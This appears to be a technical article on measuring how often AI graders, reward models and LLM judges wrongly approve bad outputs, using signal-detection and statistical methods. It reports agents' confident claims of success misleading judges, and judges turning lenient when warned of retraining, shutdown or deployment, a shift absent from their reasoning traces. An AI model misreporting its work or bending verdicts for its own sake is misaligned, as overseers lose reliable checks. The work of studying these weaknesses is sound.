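# Detecting over-lenient AI graders and reward models from their approval patterns

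## What it means for a grader to be too lenient

An AI grader judges whether another AI system's output, such as an answer, a program or a summary, is good enough. Developers use graders because language models produce far more text than people can check. In evaluation, a grader marks a model's outputs on a test set, and the share it approves becomes the model's score. In training, the grader's verdicts serve as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the model produce more outputs like the ones approved. A grader that approves bad outputs too readily therefore inflates scores in evaluation and can reward a model for bad work in training.

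Three kinds of AI system do this grading. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted for a verdict. A learned verifier is a model trained for one checking task, such as deciding whether a final answer matches a reference answer. A reward model, usually trained on human comparisons, gives each response a numerical score, and it becomes a grader once someone sets a pass mark. Ordinary programs can also check outputs, by comparing an answer with a key or by running unit tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the same two error rates to describe the mistakes of these programs and of AI graders, so most of the arithmetic below applies to both.

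An experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, gives an idea of what a grader can contribute to training. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems and changed only the source of the reward. Accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with a grader that never saw the correct answers, and to 76.9% with the answer key itself. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, which is within the noise. (The grader is a product of the authors' own company, FuturixAI.)

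### From a score to an approval

A reward model outputs a number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The user picks a pass mark τ and approves the response when r(x, y) > τ. If the score were a trustworthy probability that the response is acceptable, the relative harms of the two possible mistakes would determine the pass mark. For example, if approving a bad response does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, approval makes sense only when that probability exceeds 0.8, the point where the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes deployed systems in roughly these terms, with a scoring model that estimates the probability that a response is acceptable and a separate policy that decides whether to show it, refuse, regenerate or escalate.

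Most reward models do not supply such a probability. They learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response y₂ to response y₁ depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Now add a constant C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so every predicted preference stays as it was and the training objective has no reason to favour one value of C(x) over another. Approvals do change. Say that two responses to one prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, two responses to a second prompt score 0.5 and −0.5, and the pass mark is 0.8. Both responses to the first prompt pass and both responses to the second fail. Add 2 to the scores for the second prompt,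 and all four pass, although the model's opinion about which response is better has not moved at all.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) pointed out this indeterminacy for ensembles of reward models, where taking the lowest or median score makes no sense if each model has its own constants. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested fixed pass marks in practice. For each of six reward models, the pass mark was set to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings. The same mark kept 26 to 35% of the other half. On a sister collection, HelpSteer2, it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the responses in the two collections come from different sources and HelpSteer2 may contain better ones. Only three of the six models had learned from pairs, so at least two of the five with the large shift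 had learned from ratings of single responses. Training on ratings fixes the constant in principle, but it does not guarantee that a pass mark will keep a similar share of responses in another collection.

There are several ways to give a reward model a more meaningful pass mark. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response. The score then becomes the log-odds of choosing a response over choosing nothing, so zero is the natural pass mark. They wanted to improve a common procedure in which a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, which may be only the least bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses returned this way more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32, and a calibrated pass mark cut such failures by 70%. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use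 a separate pass mark for each prompt. Under their assumptions about noise, the best one is halfway between the average scores of the good and bad responses to that prompt.

A third option is to calibrate the score against labelled examples. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 of them, but their grader was still overconfident on problems that the model in training mostly failed. It gave answers to those problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. A pass mark that suits ordinary problems would probably be too low for hard ones.

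### The approval rate and what lies behind it

Five quantities recur in everything that follows.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | true pass rate | share of the outputs in a set that are in fact good enough |
| p | approval rate | share of all outputs in the set that the grader approves |
| TAR | true approval rate | share of the good outputs that the grader approves |
| FAR | false approval rate | share of the bad outputs that the grader approves |
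| J | acceptance gap | TAR − FAR |

In medical statistics, TAR is called sensitivity, 1 − FAR specificity, and J Youden's index.

A grader is over-lenient when its false approval rate exceeds the tolerance set for its use. That tolerance depends on how much harm the grader's mistakes would cause, so the same grader may be acceptable for ranking chatbots and far too lenient for checking medical advice.

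The approval rate follows from the other quantities by simple counting. In a set of N outputs, θN are good, and the grader approves a share TAR of them. The remaining (1 − θ)N are bad, and the grader approves a share FAR of those. Add the two groups of approvals and divide by N:

p = θ·TAR + (1 − θ)·FAR

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity from the law of total probability. It can also be written as p = FAR + J·θ, which shows more clearly that when the quality θ of a set improves, the approval rate p rises by only J times as much.

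Someone watching a grader at work can observe only p. This gives one equation with three unknowns, so very different graders can produce the same p. The two hypothetical graders below each mark 1,000 outputs.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate θ | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| TAR | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FAR | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Good outputs approved | 570 of 600 | 836 of 880 |
| Bad outputs approved | 280 of 400 | 12 of 120 |
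| Approval rate p | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 33% | 1.4% |

Graders A and B have approval rates that differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but only A is too lenient. A approves most of the bad outputs it receives, and a third of the outputs it approves should have failed. B is fairly strict, and its approval rate is similar because it receives a good set of outputs.

A lenient grader can also report a score below the true one, so a modest score does not prove that the grader is strict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with FAR 0.30 and TAR 0.90. When fewer than 75% of the outputs are good, the judge's approval rate overstates θ. Above 75%, the good outputs it rejects outnumber the bad ones it approves, so its approval rate understates θ. For example, when θ is 0.90, the judge approves 84% of the outputs.

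Any test for leniency needs information besides p. One source is a sample of outputs with trusted labels, which also makes it possible to estimate θ from p. Another is a set of known-bad outputs, which an evaluator builds or chooses so that any approval is an error. A label-free test uses only the graders' verdicts, but it must make assumptions about how their mistakes are related.

### Lenient graders and rubber stamps

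The acceptance gap J measures how much a grader's verdict depends on quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that approves good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that approves bad outputs more often than good ones. A rubber stamp is a grader with J = 0 and a high chance of approving. In the extreme case, the grader approves everything, so TAR and FAR are both 1 and the approval rate p is 100% regardless of output quality.

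An over-lenient grader's approvals can still carry some information, as with Grader A above, which has a FAR of 0.70 but a J of 0.25. This matters a good deal in training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. A constant chance of false approval raises the rewards of good and bad outputs alike, so it cancels out in the comparison, and what remains is proportional to J. In its model, the share of bad outputs falls towards zero if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and rises towards one if J is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, with artificial errors in the reward, showed the same turning point at J = 0.

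*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applies this result to unit tests that accept too many wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. It found that training did not make the wrong programs more common, as the theory predicts, but that close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Because J is an average over a set of outputs, it can look good even when the grader fails badly on part of the set.

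### A low threshold or a poor eye

A high false approval rate can have two causes. The grader may be able to distinguish good outputs from bad ones but have too low a threshold for approval. Or it may be unable to distinguish them, in which case it will rate many bad outputs highly whatever its threshold.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, puts a number on each. It assumes that every output gives the grader some amount of evidence of quality. The evidence varies from one output to the next, following one bell curve for bad outputs and another, further to the right, for good ones. The grader approves when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime). The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both can be worked out from the two approval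 rates:

d′ = z(TAR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [ z(TAR) + z(FAR) ]

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. With approval as the positive response, a negative c means a lenient threshold. (The theory's own name for d′ is sensitivity, which invites confusion with the medical term for TAR.)

The remedies differ because raising the pass mark changes c but not d′. Suppose three hypothetical graders each approve 70% of bad outputs, and each one's pass mark is raised until it approves only 10% of them.

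| | d′ | c before | TAR before | TAR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning but lax | 2.93 | −1.99 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weak (grader A) | 1.12 | −1.08 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Rubber stamp | 0 | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With the higher mark, the discerning grader rejects about one good output in twenty but becomes useful. Grader A now also rejects more than half of the good outputs. The rubber stamp only approves fewer outputs, good and bad alike. A grader with a low d′ needs to be replaced, trained further, or given better evidence.

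*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which graders' threshold shifted while their ability hardly changed, though the shift was towards strictness. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error. The experimenters varied the accompanying account of how the recommendation had come about, and whether each customer review in the evidence named the restaurant it described. Without those names, the models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. They caught nearly all of the errors throughout. Accuracy dropped from 0.80 to 0.70 because the threshold was stricter, not because the models were less able to tell correct recommendations from flawed ones, since d′ hardly changed (2.42 and 2.66). By the paper's estimate, the stricter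 threshold is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

The two formulas assume bell curves of equal width, which may well be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the theory to three models answering factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Across his 168,000 trials, changing the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, shifted the measured separation between right and wrong answers, not just the criterion. Those models were answering questions rather than grading, so this result may not transfer exactly, but it is a reason to recalculate both d′ and c after any change to a judge's settings.

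### Why accuracy hides leniency

The usual summary of a grader is its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct:

accuracy = θ·TAR + (1 − θ)·(1 − FAR)

Accuracy weights FAR by 1 − θ, the share of outputs that are bad. If 90% of the outputs in a set are good, that weight is 0.1, so a grader whose FAR rises from 0 to 0.50 loses only 5 points of accuracy. A grader that approves everything scores 90% on such a set. A careful grader with TAR 0.88 and FAR 0.05 scores 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 88.7%, so a ranking by accuracy would place it below the grader that approves everything.

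The acceptance gap, J, avoids this defect because it gives good and bad outputs equal weight, however many there are of each. J is 0.83 for the careful grader and 0 for the one that approves everything. Balanced accuracy, the average of TAR and 1 − FAR, also avoids the defect, because it equals (1 + J)/2. But J cannot replace FAR either. A grader with TAR 0.99 and FAR 0.30 has a J of 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.68 of a grader with TAR 0.70 and FAR 0.02. If the highest tolerable FAR is 5%, only the second grader is usable.

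### How many verdicts are really independent

Many tests for leniency combine verdicts, either from several graders or from one grader on several outputs. The value of combining them depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Two verdicts are conditionally independent if, once the true quality of the output is fixed, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If two graders each approve 30% of bad outputs and their verdicts are conditionally independent, both will approve the same bad output 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they approve exactly the same bad outputs, both will approve 30% of them, and the second grader adds no protection.

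Conditional independence means that graders' verdicts are independent once the quality of the output is fixed. Two perfect graders agree on every output, but their verdicts are still conditionally independent because the quality of the output explains all of the agreement. Shared mistakes can violate this condition. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to the particular prompt or response once its correctness is given, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Two judges biased toward the same opening phrase will make the same systematic error on the same outputs.

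Effective sample size expresses the loss. It is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. If n observations have the same variance s², and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (s²/n)·(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For independent observations it would be s²/n. Setting the first expression equal to the variance from n_eff independent observations gives

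n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, any number of observations provides no more information than two independent ones.

Correlations of this size do occur. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the failures of answer checkers had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same problem, though some of that correlation may come from the problem's difficulty. By the formula, eight such observations are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent ones. They also report a finding that nine leading language-model judges provide about two effective votes. This would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges, and adding a hundred similar judges would still leave fewer than two and a half effective votes.

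Correlation between verdicts on the same prompt widens the error bars on a grader's approval rate. With 200 prompts, eight answers to each and an approval rate of 85%, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points if the 1,600 verdicts were independent. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.53, they are worth about 340 independent ones and the standard error is 1.9 points, so a difference between two graders that looked decisive may be noise. Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts themselves, including any that arises because the answers to an easy prompt are all good. When counting how many separate opinions a panel of graders provides, the relevant ρ is the correlation between their errors, and estimating it normally requires outputs whose true quality is known.

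## How lenient AI graders have been measured to be

Researchers measure a grader's false approval rate by giving it outputs already known to be good or bad, usually from human labels. In the studies below, the rate ranges from about 2% to nearly 99%, depending on the grader, the task and how convincing the bad outputs are. Most of the graders leaned towards approval, but some were much too strict. Some of the published evidence of leniency reflects the make-up of the test set more than the grader.

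### Judges of code feedback and computer use

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback that models write to help students fix faulty Python programs. The model receives the student's program, the problem description and the test cases. Good feedback can take many forms, so no answer key can check it. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 programs, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items. They judged about 7.5% of it invalid, because it was wrong or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

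Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also approved more than 75% of the invalid feedback. A judge with approval rates of exactly 96% and 75% would still be right about 91% of the time, because little of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy would be about 82%.

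Combining the judges' verdicts helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19% of the invalid feedback. A rule that let any four judges veto an item raised the rejection rate to 31% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback, but the researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best number.

Judges of computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer or phone through its screen, have done better. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recorded runs. Each judge saw the instruction, the agent's account of its reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people had independently labelled every run, and two senior reviewers had settled disagreements. The median judge approved 21% of the failed runs, and the range was 8% to 54%. The strictest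 judge also rejected 27% of the successful runs.

Across all the judges, false approvals outnumbered false rejections by about three to one, and for the strongest judges by about two to one. This is partly because 57% of the runs had failed, so the judges had more chances to approve wrongly than to reject wrongly. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, approved 11% of the failed runs and rejected 9% of the successful ones. These similar rates produced about 64 false approvals and 39 false rejections.

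Every judge's most common mistake was to pass an incomplete task, and these mistakes made up two-thirds of all errors. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account. When the experimenters removed the text describing the agent's reasoning and actions, 23% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 7% when they altered the screenshots. Judges may therefore pass an agent that confidently claims success at the end of a run, even if it didn't finish the task.

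Sun and colleagues also assembled a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 approved 30% of the failed runs in this set, compared with 11% in their other set. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved 98.5% of the failed runs and 98.8% of the successful ones, so its approval gave almost no information about whether a run had succeeded. A grader's false approval rate therefore depends on the kind of bad output it is tested on, and can be much higher for bad outputs that look good.

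### When counts of errors exaggerate leniency

Search engines are usually tested on collections of queries and passages whose relevance people have graded. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judge passages from two such collections, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. When the models had to choose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", they rated 19% to 45% of the passages too high and 2% to 11% too low.

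These percentages are shares of all the passages, whereas FAR is a share of the irrelevant ones. The two are related by

share rated too high = (1 − θ)·FAR

where θ is the share of passages that are in fact relevant. The agreement statistics in the paper (Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance) imply that θ was about 27% in the 2019 collection and 15% in the 2020 one. This is enough to calculate the two error rates, which look like this for 2019:

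| Model | Rated too high | Rated too low | Irrelevant passages approved (FAR) | Relevant passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 4% | 52% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 11% | 26% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 7% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 6% | 28% | 23% |

All four models rated more passages too high than too low, but only Gemma was clearly lenient. Llama was more likely to reject a relevant passage than to approve an irrelevant one. It rated more passages too high than too low because nearly three-quarters of all the passages were irrelevant. The same was true on the 2020 collection.

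Some of the false approvals may come from a looser reading of "relevant". People had graded the passages from 0 to 3, and the collections count a grade of 1, "related", as irrelevant. But definitions don't explain all of the overrating. When Yu and colleagues expanded passages without changing their meaning, passages that had received low grades tended to receive higher ones. The models' confidence didn't help identify their mistakes, since it averaged over 95% for both wrong and right yes-or-no verdicts.

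Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, use yet another measure. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals:

leniency = (1 − θ)·FAR / [ (1 − θ)·FAR + θ·(1 − TAR) ]

Leniency, the share of a grader's errors that are approvals, can be high even for a grader that rarely approves a bad output. For example, suppose two graders each mark 500 good and 500 bad outputs. The first approves all the good ones and 5 of the bad ones, so its FAR is 1%, but its leniency is 100% because all of its errors are approvals. The second approves 200 bad outputs and rejects 250 good ones, so its FAR is 40% but its leniency is only 44%. Leniency also depends on θ, so it can fairly compare only graders that have marked the same outputs, much as research on essay scoring compares the severity of markers who have read the same essays.

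Vaugrante and Hagendorff built 60 judge designs from ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design marked the same 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems, with the correct answers provided. All 60 designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but leniency, the share of errors that were false approvals, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. For an average judge, which made about 21 errors, this is roughly a change from 17 false approvals and 4 false rejections to 11 and 10. The total number of errors hardly changed, which suggests that longer prompts made the judges stricter but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

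The choice of model mattered even more than the prompt, while reasoning effort made almost no difference. In every design, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false approvals. The answers it graded came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Flash may have favoured the work of a related model.

A serious limitation is that the labels came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an answer, the study took their verdict as the truth, and the researchers resolved only the other 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the judges approved the same wrong answer, the study would count their verdict as correct. It can therefore show which judges are more lenient than others, but it would miss any leniency they all share.

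### Graders that are too strict

Some graders err mostly by being too strict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested language-model judges on short answers to general-knowledge questions, giving the judges a list of reference answers for each question. Two annotators looked up the facts and labelled 400 answers without seeing the list. A judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts approved about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected about 20% of the correct ones. Two judges that gave finer scores were also strict. On average, they gave wrong answers 0.06 to 0.07 and scored correct ones 0.16 to 0.17 below full marks.

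The main cause was incomplete lists of reference answers. In earlier data, annotators had found 26 factually correct answers that had been labeled wrong based on the references. Judges with only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3, while judges that also received evidence from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The remedy was better evidence rather than a lower threshold. Feng and colleagues built a grader that uses such evidence. It reduced the shortfall on correct answers to 0.08 and gave wrong answers an average score of 0.07.

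A judge without a reference answer has to work out for itself whether an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier in this position, whose false approval rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers became stronger. A stronger model's wrong answers are probably more convincing. This rise in false approvals is a particular worry in training, where the model improves while the grader stays the same. The same verifier rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a judge without a reference can also make many false rejections. Having a reference does not guarantee strictness either, since the judges in the 60-design comparison had the correct answer and, with the shortest prompt, most of their errors were still false approvals.

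Gupta and Joshi report two mathematics graders that tend to err in opposite directions. A language-model verifier approved 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of 500 problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in AceMath's test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes, so the 2.0% may understate how often it approves wrong answers in practice. Its strictness also depends on the pass mark.

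### Whether the threshold or the discrimination is at fault

We can calculate d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold, lenient when negative) for these graders from the published rates. The first row describes a judge exactly at the limits that Jain and colleagues give for most of their judges.

| Grader and task | TAR | FAR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, code feedback | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.1 | −1.2 |
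| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 0.84 | 0.47 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, relevance (2019) | 0.86 | 0.52 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Language-model verifier, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.34 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 0.98 | 0.20 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 0.91 | 0.11 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard computer use | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Yes-or-no judge with references, general knowledge | 0.80 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
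| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 0.61 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Comparisons within a task are more informative than comparisons between tasks, which may only reflect how hard the tasks are. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more invalid feedback than the other judges, but its d′ is about the same as the typical judge's, so it was probably stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. Both were poor at telling them apart. If the typical judge raised its threshold until it approved only 10% of the invalid feedback, it would approve only about 42% of the valid feedback.

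Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated successful runs from failed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did, but it approved nearly twice as many of the failed runs because its threshold was lower. With a threshold halfway between the two bell curves, it would approve about 92% of the successful runs and 8% of the failed ones. A stricter prompt might be enough to fix a grader like this.

On the hard set of computer-use runs, Claude Opus 4.8 made many more false approvals and false rejections. Its discrimination (d′) fell from 2.6 to 1.0, while its threshold (c) stayed close to zero.

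### How context changes leniency

A grader's leniency can also change when the output it judges stays the same. In many checking systems, a model looks for mistakes and then repairs them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether this affects the model's next verdict. Three open models judged step-by-step mathematics solutions that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. In the main condition, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a solution to a different problem. In the control condition, it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. Both conditions used the same solutions and the same judging instructions.

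After the checking and repair, the models wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions. The rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control, across all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions. (The paper calls this rate the false-alarm rate, or FAR, which is different from the false approval rate.) In one model, Ministral-3-14B, an earlier exchange about a faulty solution reduced wrongful rejections by a further 5.6 points, even though the model had just found a mistake.

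Fewer rejections could mean better judgment or just more leniency, so the researchers also tested the models on incorrect solutions. With the main wording, wrongful rejections were 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points lower in the three models than with no earlier exchange, and false approvals were 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points higher. The criterion c moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts were statistically reliable. No change in d′ was statistically reliable, but the test for d′ was only half as sensitive and could have missed a small improvement.

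This shift towards leniency was an improvement because the models had been too strict. Without any earlier exchange, they rejected 19%, 23% and 69% of the correct solutions. A hand check of 50 of the strictest model's wrongful rejections found that 41 had no reasonable basis. When two of the models could reason before answering, they rejected only about 6% of the correct solutions. Their threshold still shifted, but the shift no longer had a measurable benefit. Not all models may shift towards leniency. Wrongful rejections rose by 1.6 points for Gemma-4-31B, which Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded from the main analysis because it hardly responded to changes in framing.

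Telling a grader the consequences of its verdict can also shift its threshold. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe or unsafe. The responses included good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and subtly flawed ones. The models judged them first with a neutral system prompt, then with one of three warnings that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

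DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shifted the most. Under the neutral prompt, it labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses to HarmBench prompts as unsafe. When told that high scores would lead to deployment, it labelled only 23.3% as unsafe. The researchers had expected this warning to make judges stricter.

The paper reports that 58 of 72 combinations of judge, warning, dataset and response type moved towards leniency, but this count includes combinations that did not change. Its detailed tables show that 46 became more lenient, 10 stayed the same and 16 became stricter, so the count should be 56 even with the unchanged combinations included. The 72 results are not independent, because all three warnings are compared with the same baseline. The neutral prompt also had no extra text to match the warnings, so some of the effect could come from adding any text about a safety evaluation.

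The paper does not separate the threshold from discrimination, but its tables contain the necessary rates. On HarmBench, the warning about retraining had these effects:

| Judge | Good answers approved | Subtly harmful answers approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90% → 93% | 61% → 67% | 0.99 → 1.01 | −0.78 → −0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91% → 94% | 67% → 74% | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.88 → −1.10 |
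| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% → 88% | 61% → 67% | 0.79 → 0.73 | −0.68 → −0.81 |

All three judges approved more answers of both kinds, and d′ hardly changed, so the shift was mainly in the threshold. On a second safety dataset, WildGuard, the shifts were less consistent, and Qwen2.5-72B became slightly stricter on balance. The high approval rates for subtly harmful answers are not reliable estimates of FAR, because the researchers labeled the answers by how they produced them, and some may be harmless. This matters less when comparing prompts, since the judges graded the same answers each time.

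Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's reasoning traces for words connected with retraining, shutdown, deployment or other consequences, and found none. Someone who read only this judge's explanations would have missed the shift, which appeared when it graded the same responses under different prompts.

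## Approval rates on outputs of known quality

An evaluator who knows how many outputs in a set are good can sometimes detect a lenient grader by counting its approvals. If the grader approves more outputs than there are good ones, some of its approvals must be wrong.

### A lower bound on the false approval rate

An evaluator who knows how many outputs are good, but not which ones, can still calculate a minimum false approval rate (FAR) for a grader. Suppose that 80 of 200 outputs are good and the grader approves 120. Even if the grader approves all 80 good outputs, its other 40 approvals must be for bad ones. The set contains 120 bad outputs, so the FAR is at least 40/120, or 33%.

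The general formula comes from the identity p = θ·TAR + (1 − θ)·FAR. Solving it for FAR gives

FAR = (p − θ·TAR) / (1 − θ)

The right-hand side is smallest when TAR is largest, and TAR cannot exceed 1. Therefore

FAR ≥ (p − θ) / (1 − θ)

In the example, θ is 0.4 and p is 0.6, so the bound is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. When p is below θ, the formula gives a negative number, which is useless as a bound.

Social scientists have used this reasoning since 1953, when Duncan and Davis published what is now called the method of bounds. They faced the same kind of problem, because they wanted to infer how two groups of people differed but had only totals for each district. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, which includes an upper bound, and proves that neither bound can be improved without more information. In the example, the upper bound is 100%,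 because the grader could have approved all 120 bad outputs and none of the good ones.

Such a grader would be very strange, and we can rule it out with the mild assumption that the grader approves good outputs at least as often as bad ones. Its FAR then cannot exceed p, because p is a weighted average of TAR and FAR, so the FAR in the example lies between 33% and 60%. Elzayn and colleagues narrow such ranges in this way, assuming only the direction of a difference, not its size. Evidence that the grader rejects some good outputs would raise the lower limit. If the TAR is at most 0.9, for instance, the FAR is at least (0.6 − 0.36)/0.6, or 40%.

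Splitting the set can also raise the lower bound. Say that the 200 outputs come from two sources:

| | Outputs | Good | Approved | Approvals that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 100 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Both | 200 | 80 | 120 | 50 |

The grader approved at least 50 of the 120 bad outputs, so the bound is now 42%. The totals alone gave 33% because the shortage of approvals for source 1 offset part of the excess for source 2. Splitting the outputs by source never lowers the bound, and it works even if the grader treats the two sources differently. However, the evaluator must know how many outputs from each source are good.

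### When only the population's pass rate is known

Often θ describes the population that the outputs came from, not the sample itself. An evaluator might know from earlier work that a model answers 40% of a certain kind of question correctly, and then draw 200 new answers. The sample could easily contain 90 good answers instead of the expected 80, so the evaluator can no longer be certain of the 40 wrong approvals and needs a statistical test.

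Suppose the highest tolerable FAR is 10%. The hypothesis to test is that the grader meets this limit. Under that hypothesis, its approval rate is highest when it approves every good output and exactly 10% of the bad ones:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46

A grader within the limit would therefore approve at most about 92 of 200 outputs on average. The one-sided binomial test asks how likely it would be to reach the observed number, k, or more by chance:

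P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · 0.46^i · 0.54^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. For 120 approvals out of 200, the probability is about 1 in 20,000, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis with some confidence. At the usual 5% significance level, 105 approvals would have been enough.

The same data show with 95% confidence that the grader's long-run approval rate is at least 54%, so its FAR is at least (0.54 − 0.40)/0.60, or 23%. This bound is weaker than the 33% from the exact count because it allows for chance.

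The test easily misses lenient graders when most outputs are good. A grader with TAR 0.95 and FAR 0.50 approves 68% of outputs when θ is 0.4, far above the limit of 46%. When θ is 0.9, it approves 90.5%, just under the limit of 91%. A larger sample would not expose it, because the good outputs it rejects offset the bad ones it approves. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a grader is strict.

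An error in θ, the true pass rate, can be just as damaging. If θ were 0.5 rather than 0.4, the limit would be 55% and 120 approvals would no longer be significant (probability about 0.09). The binomial formula also assumes that the 200 verdicts are independent, so several answers to the same prompt should count for less, based on the formula for effective sample size.

### Known-bad outputs

These difficulties with θ disappear if every output in the set is bad. Then θ = 0, the TAR term drops out, and the identity reduces to p = FAR, so the evaluator can measure the false approval rate directly as the share of outputs approved.

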